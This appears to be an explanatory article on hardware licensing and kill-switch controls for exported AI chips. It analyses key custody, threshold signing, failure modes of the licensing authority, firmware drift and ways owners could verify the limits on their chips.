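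Representative Bill Foster wants the kind of control that Nvidia opposes. In May 2025, Reuters reported that he planned a bill aimed at tracking chips and preventing them from booting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Reuters described preventing booting as technically harder than tracking. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it, as the Spanish-language news site Infobae notes.

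In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the bill would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip would have to pass a license check before it could connect.

News accounts of the plan don't specify who would issue the licenses, how long they would last or what "connect" means. If a chip needed a license only to join an outside network, smugglers could avoid needing one by keeping the chip off such networks. A license that never expired would work like an activation code, which could prevent a thief from starting a new chip but couldn't shut down one already in use. Nvidia's private assurance to Foster covered only tracking, so it isn't evidence that the company thinks licensing is practical.

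### Does Nvidia's argument apply to an open license check?

Reber mainly objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". With a published license check, the buyer knows about the control before paying, can see how much allowance is left and can plan the next renewal. In Petrie's main design, the chip stores only a public key, so the manufacturer could publish the whole circuit without revealing a secret. The authority also has no "off" command to send. The check is less like the parking brake than like a car that won't start without a current registration. The driver can see the expiry date but still depends on the office that renews it.

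The argument about hackers is also weaker for licenses, though it still applies. Someone who stole the key to a remote kill switch could shut down every chip the command reached, whereas a stolen license key could be used to keep barred chips running. That would defeat the authority's restrictions but leave honest owners' chips working. To stop those chips, an attacker would have to destroy the signing keys or block license deliveries, and even then the chips would keep running on the licenses they already had.

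Numbered licenses are an exception. A thief with the key could forge a license with an enormous number and slip it into an owner's files. If the chip accepted it, the chip would then reject every genuine license because its number was too low. A designer could prevent this by making the chip also reject any number too far above the last one it accepted.

Reber's argument about a single point of failure is stronger. The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design all depend on the same authority, so their redundancy doesn't help an owner if that authority fails. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to exploit the blocks to prevent legitimate use, but he leaves open how the authority decides what is legitimate.

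Publication doesn't address the objection about user control. Nvidia already sells software that slows down without a current license, so it can hardly object to expiry itself, but a chip license would also give a third party power over hardware that the customer owns.

### What each key can do

Petrie and others propose that a regulator approve licenses and that the chipmaker at most deliver them. Nvidia seems content to leave export restrictions to officials. TechRadar reports that in late 2026 the company expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to set them.

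That separation means little if the chipmaker can change the license check. In the 2024 firmware design the chip trusts any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, so the chipmaker could remove the check or make the chip accept a different authority's key. In the 2025 design the license key is part of the circuit and no update can replace it. An owner therefore needs to know who holds each of these keys:

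| Key | Usual holder | What a thief could do with it | What happens if every copy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| License key | Authority | Keep barred chips running | Chips stop as their licenses run out |
| Firmware key | Chipmaker | Remove the check, or add a report or halt, on chips that install the update | Chips get no more security fixes |
| Key for a remote "off" command | Operator of the kill switch | Stop every chip the command reaches | Nobody can send the command |
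| Chip's private key | The chip itself | Answer location checks in the chip's place | The chip can't sign reports |

The firmware key matters more under FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a deadline for firmware updates, and if everyone lost the key, chips subject to that deadline would stop working when it passed, just as if they had lost their licenses.

In the same design, a tamper detector wipes the chip's secrets if someone opens the enclosure, and can also destroy the chip. The detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote message could trigger it.

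### Sharing the power to sign

Designers can require several signatures to stop one person from misusing a key. Petrie recommends this as a defense against theft, because stealing one key isn't enough if independent parties must cooperate. But for the owner of a licensed chip, a refusal to sign is usually more dangerous than an unauthorized signature, and requiring more signatures makes refusal easier.

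Suppose *n* bodies hold keys and a license needs *k* signatures. A thief has to steal *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 bodies can halt the chips by refusing. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making theft harder makes a halt easier unless more bodies join. With five bodies, the choices look like this:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to halt the chips | Lost keys the system can survive |
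|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring fewer signatures also makes outages less likely to stop licensing. If each of the five offices is out of action 1% of the time, a scheme that needs all five signatures can't issue licenses about 5% of the time, while one that needs any three is down about 0.001% of the time. The 0.001% figure holds only if the offices fail independently. Agencies that use the same signing software or answer to the same president would tend to fail or refuse together.

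If two rival states both had to sign every license, neither could license its own chips without the other's consent, and each could halt the other's chips by refusing. The risk of retaliation might keep both from doing so. To limit the damage from a veto, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions requiring several states' approval only for certain actions, such as large new training runs. A state that refused could then delay a new model but couldn't shut down the other's existing services.

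Shared signing fits export controls less well. The United States is very unlikely to let a Chinese agency co-sign licenses for chips it wants to keep out of China. It might give a share of the signing key to Malaysia or another country that hosts the data centers, which would at least keep Washington from halting the chips on its own.

In *threshold signing*, each body holds a share of one private key, and enough of them working together can produce a single ordinary signature without anyone assembling the whole key. The chip then needs to check only that signature, not five separate ones. The bodies can also replace their shares periodically without changing the public key, which makes a previously stolen share useless if the honest bodies have deleted their old ones.

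### Stolen and lost keys

A manufacturer can't change a public key built into a finished chip, so if a thief obtained the whole private key, the authority could neither cancel nor replace it for chips already in use.

Petrie recommends separate keys for batches of chips, which would limit the damage from an exposed key, but only if the batches are small. His main goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so an authority licensing 5 million chips would need at least 500 keys. The keys would also have to be stored in different places, or one break-in could expose them all.

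Giving each batch of chips its own key also conflicts with Petrie's preference for hardwired keys. The masks, the stencils that print the circuit, set a hardwired key, so each new key requires changing at least one mask. The manufacturer could instead write the key into fuses after production, but Petrie warns that somebody might write the wrong one by accident or on purpose.

An attacker could also destroy every copy of a key, or the authority could lose them, and Petrie notes that the chips would then be permanently disabled. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, with tamper-resistant storage and guards, but every extra copy gives a thief another target. Another advantage of shared signing is that it provides a backup without full copies of the key. In a three-of-five scheme, two bodies could lose their shares in a fire or a war and the other three could still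 issue licenses, while a single share would be useless to a thief.

### Guaranteed minimum uses

FlexHEG's permanent basic rules would let the authority refuse only some kinds of work, which would leave it less power to abuse. A hospital, for example, could keep using an approved diagnostic model even if its license application failed. Reber lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that contain Nvidia processors. Most of these systems probably don't use the large data center chips that licensing would cover, but those that do would be good candidates for a guarantee of continued use.

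Another basic rule would let chips work without a license in clusters up to a set size, such as eight chips. A small laboratory would never have to apply for a license, but a thief with 500 chips could set up 62 clusters of eight. Those clusters could run many existing models, though they would be poorly suited to training a very large one. Any guarantee the authority gives honest owners would also cover thieves, so it has to decide how much computing it can tolerate thieves having.

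The same approach could make a deal between states more secure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a leading AI developer placing its model on chips that another state controls. That state could use the model privately but couldn't copy or modify it, and the developer could never withdraw it. This would work only if the model needed no expiring license and no later update could revoke the state's permission to use it.

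### When the authority fails or refuses wrongly

If chips ran freely after 30 days without a license, an owner barred by the licensing authority could wait 30 days and then use them. A chip can't distinguish a barred owner from a collapsed authority, because no license arrives in either case. A fallback for collapse therefore needs a decision by someone other than the authority or the chip's owner.

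The authority could sign a month's worth of numbered licenses in advance and leave them with a court in another country. If the authority stopped working, the court could release the licenses but couldn't create more. A second issuer with its own key would last longer than the stored licenses and would also work with random nonces, but it would give thieves another key to target.

Companies need time to appeal a wrongful refusal before their licenses run out. Suppose a company has seven days of licenses left when the authority refuses to renew, and a court needs 21 days to make a temporary ruling. The chips would sit idle for two weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a company with 10,000 chips would lose about $6.7 million, even if it won. The authority could instead keep issuing licenses until the temporary ruling, except for chips that an inspector had found missing.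 It would then take two weeks longer to stop a dishonest owner.

A court also needs a record to review. FlexHEG's designers would ideally make discretionary powers such as licensing verifiable. The authority could, for example, publish a signed code for every application and decision in a log that it can't secretly alter. It could then give a judge the details of a case, and the judge could check that nobody had changed them.

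The licensing scheme might also end because a treaty collapsed or a legislature repealed the law. Without a plan for this, every licensed chip would stop working permanently. The key holders could agree to publish the private key on a certain date or after a defined failure, so that anyone could sign licenses for their own chips. In a three-of-five arrangement, three holders could publish the key even if the other two had disappeared, but they could also publish it without permission.

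### Drift from one design to the other

Suppose a company buys chips that use numbered licenses and send no data out. Two years later the chipmaker releases firmware that fixes a dangerous bug and also makes each chip sign a usage total. The authority then starts issuing licenses in a format that only the new firmware can read, so the company has to install the update or lose the use of its chips.

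Once a chip has installed an update, rollback protection prevents its owner from restoring the old version. This stops owners from escaping the license check, but also from returning to the terms on which they bought the chip. FlexHEG's update deadline would also prevent them from staying on the old version.

A reporting design can change just as easily. If a chip's firmware already answers location checks, an update needs to add only one rule to stop the chip from working without a recent check. The owner would then have a hybrid design.

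Drift can happen without new code. In August 2025, Nvidia issued a statement defending optional software that the user controls. Its Fleet Intelligence tool fitted that description until Nvidia made it compulsory for some overseas cloud providers, as CBS News reported. Those providers know about the software, but they must now accept it to do business with Nvidia. The tool still can't stop a chip, so the drift was toward compulsory reporting rather than a kill switch.

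In 2025, some technology policy experts warned that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls on the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Foster's plan partly confirms their warning, though he had announced both of his goals with the original proposal in May 2025.

### Promises an owner can check

A law can forbid a regulator from adding reports or a way to halt the chips, but a later law can repeal that ban. A limit that owners can test on the chips themselves protects them better.

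For a license-only design with counters, the owner can test fairly simply whether the firmware requires reports. The owner puts some chips in a room with no outgoing connection, carries in licenses for several months and sees whether the chips keep working. The owner would have to repeat the test for every firmware update, and no such test can rule out a hidden instruction to stop on a certain date.

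To look for hidden instructions, the owner needs the source code and a way to confirm that the chip is running it. The chipmaker could publish the code in a form that produces an identical file whenever anyone compiles it. An independent laboratory would compile it and compare the result with the signed firmware. The chip could then attest which firmware it is running. An owner who doesn't trust the attestation would have to rely on a hardware inspection instead.

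The chip could also require two signatures on every update, one from the chipmaker and one from a body that represents owners. That body could block an unwanted reporting feature, but it could also delay an urgent security fix. Making every update public for 60 days before it became compulsory would give owners time to study it and object, but it would also delay security fixes and give attackers time to study the bugs they repair. The chipmaker could reduce that risk by immediately offering each fix as an optional update with no other changes.

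Even if the firmware looks harmless, the chip could contain an undisclosed circuit. If the designer built the circuit into every chip, taking one apart, as in the sample audits Petrie proposes, could reveal it. If someone altered only the chips bound for one customer, examining other customers' chips would not reveal the change, so that customer should choose the sample from its own delivery. If 1% of the delivery had the extra circuit, the customer would have to destroy about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding one that did.
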